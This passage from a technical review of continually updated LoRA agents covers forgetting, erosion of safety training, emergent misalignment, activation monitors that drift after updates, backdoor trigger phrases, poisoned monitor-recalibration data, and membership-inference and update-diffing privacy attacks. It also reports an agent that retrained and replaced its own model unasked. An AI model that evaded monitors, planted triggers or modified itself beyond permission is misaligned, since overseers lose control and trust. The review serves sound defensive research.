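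The 71% figure for LoRA depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimiser that suited it best, AdamW for LoRA and plain gradient descent for the sparse method. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's Natural Questions score fell from about 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of only about a third, but it also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts compared with more than 0.7. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when every method used AdamW.

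Most existing models have no such memory, so an operator could not apply the method to them directly. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained and again reports little forgetting. Both papers mainly test facts, which an agent could also look up in a database. Skills such as debugging may be harder to separate into memory slots.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task alone

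*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a way for an operator to estimate how much an update has made a model forget without testing every earlier ability. The measure is the average of KL(old‖new), the divergence defined earlier, with the base model as the old version, and it needs only inputs from the new task. The larger the average, the more the model has forgotten.

Shenfeld and colleagues first compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy given answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and also trained a robot-control model. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them much more.

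To find the cause, they trained a small image-recognition network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how its accuracy on clothing changed. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

Suppose the network is shown a 4 and assigns probability 0.60 to "4", 0.19 to "8", 0.01 to "2" and 0.20 to "9". It could reach perfect accuracy by dropping "9" and scaling up the other three, which gives a divergence of 0.22 from the new distribution to the old. Answering "2" every time would be equally correct, but the divergence would be 4.6. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the network already produces. Supervised training moves the network towards the answers in its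 labels, even if that requires a larger change.

KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes explained 34 to 58%, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. They also worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

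The finding is limited as evidence about continuous updating. *RL's Razor* does not test a series of updates, because each run added only one task. The weight changes had full rank, so the models were not trained with small LoRA adapters. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they cannot yet explain why a shift on the new task should harm unrelated abilities. Their proof concerns KL(new‖old), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(old‖new).

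An operator who compares each version only with the one before it cannot tell how far a series of updates has moved the model from the original. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If ten updates each have a KL divergence of 0.001 from the previous version and all push the same way, the last version's divergence from the original is about 0.1, a hundred times the figure for a single update. If they push in unrelated directions, the total is nearer 0.01.

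### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but many tasks supply only examples of good work. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect from examples by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. OpenClaw-RL's hints work similarly, with a user's correction in place of the expert's answer.

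The teacher is useful because it performs well without diverging far from the base model. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them when shown an example answer. The teacher's divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in sequence: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary supervised training, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. With self-distillation, the model learned all three and kept its performance on the earlier ones, though the researchers acknowledge that some loss of prior abilities remains.

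The method took about four times as long as supervised training and used 2.5 times the computation. It also depends on a capable model. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with supervised training, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by four and seven points. The student model sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher model, which had been given a text, even though the student had not. The method learned only from expert examples, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

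### Remedies and their costs

**Replay** mixes old examples into each new training run. *MSSR* (2026) describes it as particularly practical because it changes only the data and so works with LoRA. If every daily update replayed all earlier data, a year of updates would process about 183 times as much data as training on each day's data once. Replaying a fixed amount in each update keeps the compute steady, but each past day's share shrinks as more days accumulate. *FOREVER* (2026) schedules replay according to how much the weights have changed.

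Replay also requires the operator to keep the data for as long as the agent is meant to remember what it learned from it. For an agent, this data could include users' emails and documents. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial alternative in which the unmodified base model writes some of the replay text. That text can protect the base model's abilities, but it cannot preserve what the agent later learned from users. The previous adapter could write the text instead, but it might repeat private details from its training data.

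Training each update in **separate directions** can keep updates from overlapping. The trainer restricts each new A matrix to input directions that earlier adapters do not use. This requires no old user data, but the unused directions eventually run out. A layer with 4,096 inputs has room for 256 such adapters at rank 16, enough for about eight months of daily updates. The restriction also prevents a new update from correcting an old one, because a correction has to respond to the same inputs. It protects what earlier adapters learned but not the base model's own abilities, which may use any direction.

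**Anchoring** penalises a new adapter for moving away from a reference version. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, use the previous adapter as the reference in their method, PESO. In a simplified version of the mathematics, training places each direction of the adapter at

s/(s + λ) × (best value for the new data) + λ/(s + λ) × (previous value),

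where s is how strongly the new data supports a change in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a well-supported direction with s = 9 moves 90% of the way to its new value. One with s = 0.25 moves only 20%. The previous adapter is a small file and contains no explicit user records, so storage costs little. The reference moves with every update, however, so the penalty slows drift without limiting the total.

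Anchoring to the original model limits total forgetting but slows learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes more heavily where they matter most to old abilities. This kept accuracy on the old material roughly four points higher than with plain LoRA, but stronger penalties reduced or slowed learning. The method also needs sample data in place of the original training data to estimate which changes matter.

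**One adapter per task** avoids overwriting, as long as the system can identify which adapter to use. *MSSR* notes that such designs complicate deployment, and Lin and colleagues point out that each small adapter adds only limited capacity. In Macaron-V1, choosing among only four adapters slows responses. The design also requires dividing experience into tasks, which is difficult when one conversation covers a calendar, a contract and a complaint.

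### When old preferences should fade

An agent that remembers every old preference will serve its user badly, but all four remedies are meant to prevent forgetting. Yoo and colleagues study outdated preferences in product recommendation, where a customer's tastes change. They trained a model on the earliest 60% of a set of Amazon reviews of musical instruments, then updated it on four later blocks in order. For comparison, they also divided the data so that each block contained different users.

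They compared several ways of adding frozen old adapters to a new one against simply continuing to train a single adapter. The score rewards a model for placing the customer's next item high among its top five suggestions:

| Design | Different users in each block | Same users over time |
|---|---|---|
| Add all old adapters | −8.13% | −26.77% |
| Add only the latest old adapter | −12.20% | −22.05% |
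| Add all, starting the new adapter from the previous values | −3.25% | +1.57% |
| Add only the latest, starting from the previous values | 0.00% | +2.36% |

Keeping every old adapter did the most harm when the same customers returned with new tastes, because the frozen weights mixed lasting preferences with outdated ones. Starting each update from the previous values removed this problem but gave only a small gain. Yoo and colleagues report that PESO beat both approaches on several datasets.

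An agent's user might likewise switch from formal to casual emails. An evaluation gate should then count a loss of programming ability or safety training as a fault, but not the loss of the formal style. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which stored tests check for something the agent should always keep and which should expire, and recommendation data cannot settle that decision.

### Losses that reverse during training

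The amount of forgetting a test finds can also depend on when the model is tested. The technology company Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) summarises its research on evolution strategies, a training method that scores many random variations of a model and moves the weights towards the better ones. While a model trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, its accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag fell by eight points over the first 300 rounds, but returned to about its original level by the end of the run.

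*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had reported a progressive decline in one earlier ability under the same kind of training, with 30 variations per round. Cognizant also found an average loss of about five points with 30 variations, but almost none with 256. It attributes the loss to weights drifting at random in directions the new task does not constrain, and says that averaging over more variations reduces this drift. Pulling the weights back towards the original after each step nearly removed the loss at 30 variations and added only 1 to 2% to the running time. This would be simpler with LoRA, since returning to the base model only means shrinking BA towards zero.

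Some of these results fit poorly with *RL's Razor*. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting on average than evolution strategies, even though its KL divergence on the new task was very high and theirs was low. Divergence on the old tasks tracked forgetting more closely. Cognizant also found settings in which reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. KL divergence on the new task may therefore be useful for comparing similar training methods but not very different ones, so a gate should not rely on it alone.

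*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests why some losses might be reversible. It distinguishes a fast change in the model's outputs from a much slower loss of the internal representations behind an ability, a loss that accumulates through noise in the updates. So a model whose score drops early may still have the ability. However, the HellaSwag score recovered within one long run on one task. In a series of short updates, each update might stop near the low point, and nobody has shown that the next one would bring the score back.

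### Compared with a year of daily updates

| Experiment | Updates in sequence | Content of each update |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and full fine-tuning, 2024 | 1 | A large body of code or mathematics |
| RL's Razor | 1 | One new task |
| Evolution strategies | 1 | One new task, over several hundred rounds |
| Self-distillation | 3 | One new skill |
| PESO | 4 | A block of newer reviews |
| SEAL | 8 | One passage |
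| Sparse memory | 1,000 and 1,824 | One training step on a fact or paragraph |

Daily updates add up to 365 in a year, and at that rate SEAL's series would cover about a week. The sparse memory series were longer, but 1,000 training steps spread over a year come to fewer than three a day, far less training than a typical daily update would involve.

A short series of updates can also miss a rate of loss that would be severe over a year. In SEAL's experiment, the model is updated seven more times after it learns the first passage. At the 1% loss per update imagined earlier, a score of 47% would fall to about 44% over those seven updates. The standard errors in that experiment are about two to four points, so the drop could be mistaken for noise. After 365 updates at the same rate, the score would be close to 1%. Real losses might level off well before then, but a series of eight updates is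 too short to show whether they do.

A test with more updates need not take long. Zweiger and colleagues report that training on one self-edit and checking the result takes 30 to 45 seconds, so 365 updates in a row would take three to five hours, plus the time to retest earlier passages at intervals.

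## Experiments on how updates weaken or preserve safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to behave safely in other ways. Later training can weaken this behavior just as it weakens other abilities, but the loss is easier to overlook. Users soon notice when an agent forgets how to do arithmetic, but an agent that has stopped refusing harmful requests will seem normal until somebody makes one.

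### Refusals after one round of fine-tuning

In the best-known early experiments, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

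Training on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Ten such examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five training steps.

The runs on harmless data are closer to what an honest operator would do. Qi and colleagues trained the models once through public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers:

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
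|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. Either could happen to an agent that trains on its own successes, since in nearly all of them it did what the user asked.

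Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Frequent short updates may well use both.

Adding safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

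The figures in these comparisons cannot show how much safety a LoRA adapter would lose, because the Llama-2 runs changed all the model's weights and OpenAI controlled how GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained.

### Emergent misalignment

The models in those experiments became more willing to answer harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also make models give harmful answers to harmless questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned several models on code that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and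 its apparent purpose seems to matter.

Turner and colleagues then produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible rank. Once trained, such an adapter corrects a layer's output along one fixed direction, and only the size and sign of the correction vary with the input. The training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports.

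An adapter with few weights can still have a large effect. The rank-1 setup uses α = 256, so it scales the correction by α/r = 256. The rank-32 adapters in a later study scale it by 2.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They took 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, and trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky, then safe, then risky answers. They also tried the opposite order. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A judge model scored each answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

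Misaligned answers rose sharply during the risky training, fell within 40 safe examples, and stayed rare when the risky training resumed. At first, a small amount of safe data seemed both to reverse the misalignment and to prevent it from returning.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky training could misalign the repaired model again. An operator who corrects a bad adapter by briefly training it on good examples therefore cannot assume that the correction will survive the next update.

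Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model responded to harmful questions much as before, even though it gave bad answers to harmless ones. An evaluation gate that tests only refusals could therefore approve such an adapter.

Monitoring the weights would not reliably catch it either. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, visible as a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases. Their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, though they report similar trends with medical advice.

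### Erosion over several updates

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how successive LoRA updates on harmless material affect safety. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 examples and three epochs for each. Their safety score averages three percentages: refusals of harmful prompts, truthful answers, and freedom from social bias.

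| Training method | Original | After medicine | After law | After programming | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the losses grew over the first three updates, from 13 points to 17 and then 18. Later losses were smaller, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the refusal rate nearing its floor. The order of the subjects made little difference. Ordinary LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the first three.

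#### Finding and protecting the safety directions

SafeAnchor is a training method that tries to keep updates away from the weight changes that affect safety most. To find these changes, Guo and colleagues use 500 examples of safe behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example they compute the gradient g, a list of how much the log-probability of the safe answer would change if each adapter weight changed slightly. They then combine the gradients for each layer into a matrix:

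F = (1/500) Σ g gᵀ

SafeAnchor estimates the Fisher information, F, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its weights. The main eigenvectors of F are the combinations of weight changes that affect the safe answers most, and SafeAnchor protects these combinations. On average, about eight per layer account for 90% of the total sensitivity.

When the adapter trains on a new subject, the training data produce a gradient t of their own. The trainer removes the part of t that lies along the protected directions, which form the columns of a matrix V:

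t′ = t − VVᵀt

Suppose an adapter has only two weights, the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8), and training on the new subject would change the weights by (5, 0). The part of that change along the protected direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4). The trainer subtracts it and uses the remainder, (3.2, −2.4), which is at a right angle to the protected direction. A small step along (3.2, −2.4) should barely affect the safe answers.

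Removing the whole part made the adapter worse at the new subjects, so the trainer restores some of it in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on the 500 safety examples, measured by KL divergence from the previous version.

After each subject, SafeAnchor checks the refusal rate on 200 other harmful prompts. If the rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, the adapter gets 200 steps of repair training on a mixture of safety examples and current data. SafeAnchor then looks for the safety directions again, because the update may have moved them.

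#### What the protection achieves

Most of the benefit came from the restriction on training. After three subjects, the flexible version of the restriction alone raised the safety score from 43.6 to 82.4. The output penalty added 1.3 points, and the check with repair training added another 1.5. Protecting only the directions found at the start, without searching for them again after each update, lowered the final score by about five points.

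SafeAnchor learned the new material nearly as well as ordinary LoRA, scoring 61.4 against 62.7 after three subjects. Results were similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 under SafeAnchor and to 39.2 under ordinary LoRA. O-LoRA, which trains successive adapters in separate directions but does not protect the original model's refusals, left Llama-2 with a safety score of 48.7.

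SafeAnchor still loses about two points of safety per update. At that rate, the score would halve after about 23 updates. Each tested update used 15,000 training examples, counting repeats, so smaller daily updates might do less damage. The check against the original refusal rate should also trigger more repairs as the losses build up, but five updates are too few to show whether the repairs would offset the losses.

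The protection might weaken over a longer series of updates for two reasons. Guo and colleagues warn that the method could run out of unprotected directions, though they saw no sign of this after five updates. They also trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the actual step may not stay exactly at a right angle to the protected directions.

### Agents that train on their own work

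People chose the training data in the SafeAnchor experiments, but they have less opportunity to include safety examples when an agent writes its own exercises. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after several kinds of self-training. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems and learns by trying to solve them. SEAgent, which operates a computer, identifies its recent failures and practises on tasks of increasing difficulty.

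Scores on the safety tests fell in every model trained on data it had generated itself. Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on harmful prompts every 10 steps, and safety trended downwards throughout the run. Some of the Absolute Zero models started from versions of Qwen2.5 without chat training, so they probably had less safety behaviour to lose than a finished assistant.

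SEAgent became less safe in most of the risk categories tested after self-training, even though nobody had given it harmful examples. It carried out harmful instructions that it had explicitly refused before, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

An agent can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any training. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect notes on successful strategies over three rounds of programming tasks. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

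Keeping lessons in text is therefore not safe in itself, but recovery is simple, because deleting the notes restores the agent that refused 99.4% of the requests.

### Monitors that no longer fit the model

An update can also disrupt the tools that monitor the model. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers passing through its layers) as input. The probe scores each request and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. When an adapter changes the activations, the same request can get a different score.

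Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. Duan measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that should be flagged scores higher than one that should not. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations tested after LoRA updates, but in only about 2% after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Merging the adapter made almost no difference. Probes for personal information deteriorated most often, with large drops in 57% of cases across all the updates, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals.

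An update can make a probe flag many more harmless requests without changing its AUC. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of harmless requests. If the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve and an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe will flag about 9% of them. The AUC stays the same because the update doesn't change how the requests rank against each other.

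Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this problem in publicly released models. When they moved a probe from the original Mistral-7B to its chat version, false alarms rose from about 1% to 15%, while the AUC changed by only 0.006. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the probe instead missed more harmful prompts, with the share detected falling from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

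The experiments also included LoRA adapters trained for 25, 100 and 400 steps. At the worst-affected layer, an adapter trained on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF produced 21 times the intended rate of false alarms after 25 steps, about 10 times after 100, and roughly 10 to 15 times after 400. Training on the general instructions in Alpaca produced only 1.6 times the intended rate after 25 steps. Another safety dataset caused even more false alarms than PKU-SafeRLHF, but it contained some of the test prompts.

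The average activations for harmless prompts were furthest from their original position after 25 training steps and closer to it after 100. Shire and Kim had expected longer training to do at least as much damage as shorter training. An operator who releases many short updates might therefore keep stopping near the worst point. However, each adapter started from the original model, so the experiment does not show what a series of short runs would do. It also used only one training run per dataset.

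The safety-trained adapters mainly made the probe flag too many harmless requests, though it also caught more harmful ones. These false alarms could still undermine safety, since operators will be tempted to switch off a monitor that blocks a fifth of harmless requests.

Recalibration takes little work. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new version and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate in all nine cases tested. Duan instead recommends converting the new activations back to the old format. This restored the AUC wherever Duan needed it to, but Shire and Kim found that it often left the false-alarm rate wrong. A gate for adapters should therefore test the monitor after every update, at the threshold in use.

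### Updates that improve a safety filter

Training can also improve safety when that is its goal. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that reads users' prompts before they reach the main model. Such filters often miss new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, caught 72% of harmful prompts in plain language but only 12% of the same prompts when they were encoded.

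AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million weights. It flags prompts that differ greatly from its original training data, and each flagged prompt triggers a small LoRA update. Yang and colleagues tested it on ten kinds of jailbreak. It reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2.

On ordinary prompts, the LoRA-updated model's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, stayed at about 85%, within 0.4 points of where it started. Full fine-tuning detected the new jailbreaks equally well but lowered the F1 score to 80%, so LoRA's tendency to forget less helped here.

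Yang and colleagues also trained a single filter on all ten kinds of attack in sequence. They reported 100% detection of each kind and concluded that the filter remembers earlier attacks. By their description, though, they tested each kind just after the filter had trained on it, which would not reveal later forgetting.

Live traffic would also be harder because the detector would mistake some ordinary prompts for jailbreaks. In the main experiment, every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak. The detector's published accuracy implies that it flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak, about four fifths of the flagged prompts would be ordinary. Training the filter to block every flagged prompt would teach it to reject harmless requests, so a person or another system would have to check the labels first.

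### Feedback from hostile users

Malicious users can corrupt an agent that learns from its users, and they may need little data to do it. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% by training it on ten examples with no toxic content. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the examples, so screening each example for harmful content is not enough.

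OpenClaw-RL trains after every 16 usable samples, so one persistent user could supply most of a batch. That user would still have less control than Qi and colleagues, who wrote the answers the model learned to copy and trained it on them for ten passes. A user of OpenClaw-RL can only respond to answers the agent has already given, although a written correction has more influence than a score. An experiment with hostile users in a live training loop would show how much this difference matters.

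A model trained on planted data can also pass safety tests run after training. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the phrase added. If a gate used only the ordinary test, the model would appear almost as safe as the original, which scored 1.8%.

The data used to recalibrate a monitor need protection too. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of the stored harmless prompts, the recalibrated probe caught no more than 1.7% of harmful requests. In another experiment, they gave an attacker control of the update. In three of five attempts, the attacker reduced detection of one of three targeted kinds of harm without setting off either of two automatic checks. A set of labelled harmful prompts that the attacker had not seen exposed all three successful attacks. Shire and Kim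 added this test only after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

An operator also has to control what the agent itself may change. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent had retrained and replaced its own model without being asked. Permission to train a new version should therefore be separate from permission to release it.

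## Privacy attacks on adapters and the protections tested against them

An agent that learns from its own use trains on whatever people show it, which can include emails, contracts and medical letters. Most of the evidence on how much of this text an outsider could recover comes from attacks on adapters that researchers trained once, using public text in place of private text.

Data can leak in four ways. If several users share an adapter, the agent may repeat to one of them something it learned from another. Someone who copies the adapter file can load it into the base model, which is often public, and test it for as long as they like. With copies from before and after an update, they can also compare them to see what changed. Finally, some designs send conversations to other services. MetaClaw trains in the cloud, and OpenClaw-RL has a judge model read each exchange. If another company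 runs the trainer or the judge, it receives the original text, and protecting the adapter's weights does not prevent that.

Removing names from conversations before sending them to a training service may not change their legal status. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) describes draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under the draft, if the operator can still identify the people, the text is also personal data for any company that processes it on the operator's instructions. A training service could not treat such conversations as anonymous material for improving its own products.

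### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a record, or a good guess at it, tries to tell whether the adapter was trained on it. The attacker learns nothing else, but this can be enough to do harm, for example by confirming that a certain patient's letter was among a clinic's files.

These attacks work because a model usually predicts text it has trained on better than similar text it has never seen. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log p over a record's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below some threshold.

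A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. The attacker can correct for this with the base model, which has not trained on the private data:

score = (loss under the base model) − (loss with the adapter)

Suppose a stock phrase has a loss of 1.0 under the base model and 0.9 with the adapter, while an odd note about a customer goes from 4.0 to 3.0. The stock phrase looks more like training data if we compare only the losses with the adapter, because its loss is lower. But the customer note scores higher if we measure the drop in loss, which is 1.0 for the note and only 0.1 for the stock phrase.

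Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tried fifteen attacks on LoRA adapters. Their attacker had the adapter file and the public base model but knew nothing about the training data or settings. Of the three base models they tested, Llama-2 7B leaked most. Its adapters had a rank of only 4 and trained for three passes through 8,000 or 10,000 records. The attacker then tried to separate 512 of those records from 512 similar ones the adapter had not seen. The best attacks reached these AUC values, where 0.5 is guesswork:

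| Training data | Without the base model for comparison | With the base model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

More passes through the data made the attacks stronger, and after ten passes the best AUC approached 1.0. This is a drawback of replay, which trains on old records repeatedly.

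The attacks' success also depended on which layers were adapted. On the news articles, the AUC was 0.601 for an adapter on the attention matrices alone and 0.755 for one on the MLP layers alone. Thinking Machines Lab found that models learn much better when the MLP layers are adapted, so an operator may have to choose between quality and privacy. Leaving out two of the three MLP matrices lowered the best AUC by 0.12 to 0.15. This reduced quality only a little on news and conversations, but more on medical questions. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during training, lowered the AUC by up to 0.15 at a rate of 95% and kept quality roughly stable.

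*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains why attacks on fine-tuned models succeed even though attacks on pretraining data often fail. Pretraining goes through an enormous dataset only a few times, while fine-tuning often repeats a small one, and an agent's daily records are a very small dataset.

#### Newer attacks

An AUC does not show how often an attacker can be confident about a single record. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that looks for memorisation in short stretches of a record instead of averaging over the whole record. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of records outside the training data, it found 4.8% of the records used to train a rank-32 adapter, compared with 1.8% for the comparison attack.

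How much an attacker learns from this depends on what share of the candidate records were in the training data. If half were, about five in six of the flagged records would be actual training records, but if only one in a hundred were, about one in twenty would be.

LoRA makes these attacks harder. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words across a text instead of writing from left to right. The attack's AUC fell from 0.850 with full fine-tuning to 0.528 with a rank-256 adapter, but rose to 0.638 at rank 1024.

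A low rank still does not guarantee low leakage, since the rank-4 adapters for Llama-2 leaked more than either of these. The models, training runs and attacks all differed, so an operator cannot use these results to choose a safe rank. Some of LoRA's protection may also come from the adapted model learning less. The window-based study cites work in which LoRA was not a robust defence when the adapted and fully fine-tuned models performed equally well.

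Some of the best attacks compare the target with many reference adapters, which the attacker has to train. Operators can't count on these attacks continuing to need that much computation, because *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) proposes a way to approximate such a collection with less. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests attacks on safety filters trained with LoRA. Such attacks could matter for a filter like AdaptiveGuard, which trains on prompts its users wrote.

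### Why two versions reveal more than one

The classic work on comparing versions is by Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. Their attacker can query a model from before an update and one from after it. For any phrase, the attacker adds up how much the update raised the probability of each token:

differential score = Σ (p_new − p_old)

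The attacker can recover the phrase without knowing it in advance, whereas membership inference only confirms a guess. A search program starts with single tokens, tries every possible next token, keeps the highest-scoring extensions and repeats.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 25,000 extra tokens from a newsgroup about the Middle East. They ran a search using both the original and updated models, starting from the word "Turkey". The second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. When the search used only the updated model, the phrase was not among the first 10,000 results.

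Recent experiments confirm that access to an earlier version of the model makes attacks on adapters more effective. *LoRA-Leak* used the base model as the earlier version, which raised the best AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. *JUMP* (2026) reports a larger difference for diffusion language models. Across the LoRA ranks tested, the attack's highest AUC was 0.544 without the original model and 0.675 with it. For full fine-tuning, access to the original model raised the AUC from 0.617 to 0.938.

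Both experiments compare an adapter with the model before any fine-tuning. With daily updates, an attacker might instead compare adapters from two consecutive days. The difference between them reflects only one day's training, perhaps a few dozen conversations, so each record could account for a much larger share of it. Measuring how much easier this makes the attack would require an experiment on a series of adapters.

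The old versions kept for rollback make such comparisons possible, because a thief who copies the archive gets every pair of successive adapters at once. Deletion requests can also expose data. If a person asks for their records to be removed and the operator retrains the adapter without them, the difference between the old and new versions points to exactly those records. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warn of this risk when the old version is still in circulation.

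They found that adding harmless text to an update was not a reliable defence. Limiting what the model returns worked better and did not make the model less useful. Ran and colleagues note that their attacks rely on losses, which commercial services do not give out, and they leave attacks that use only the model's text to later work. The greater risk is therefore that someone obtains the files, so the operator should encrypt old versions, restrict who can read them and delete those it no longer needs for rollback.

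### One adapter for each user or organisation

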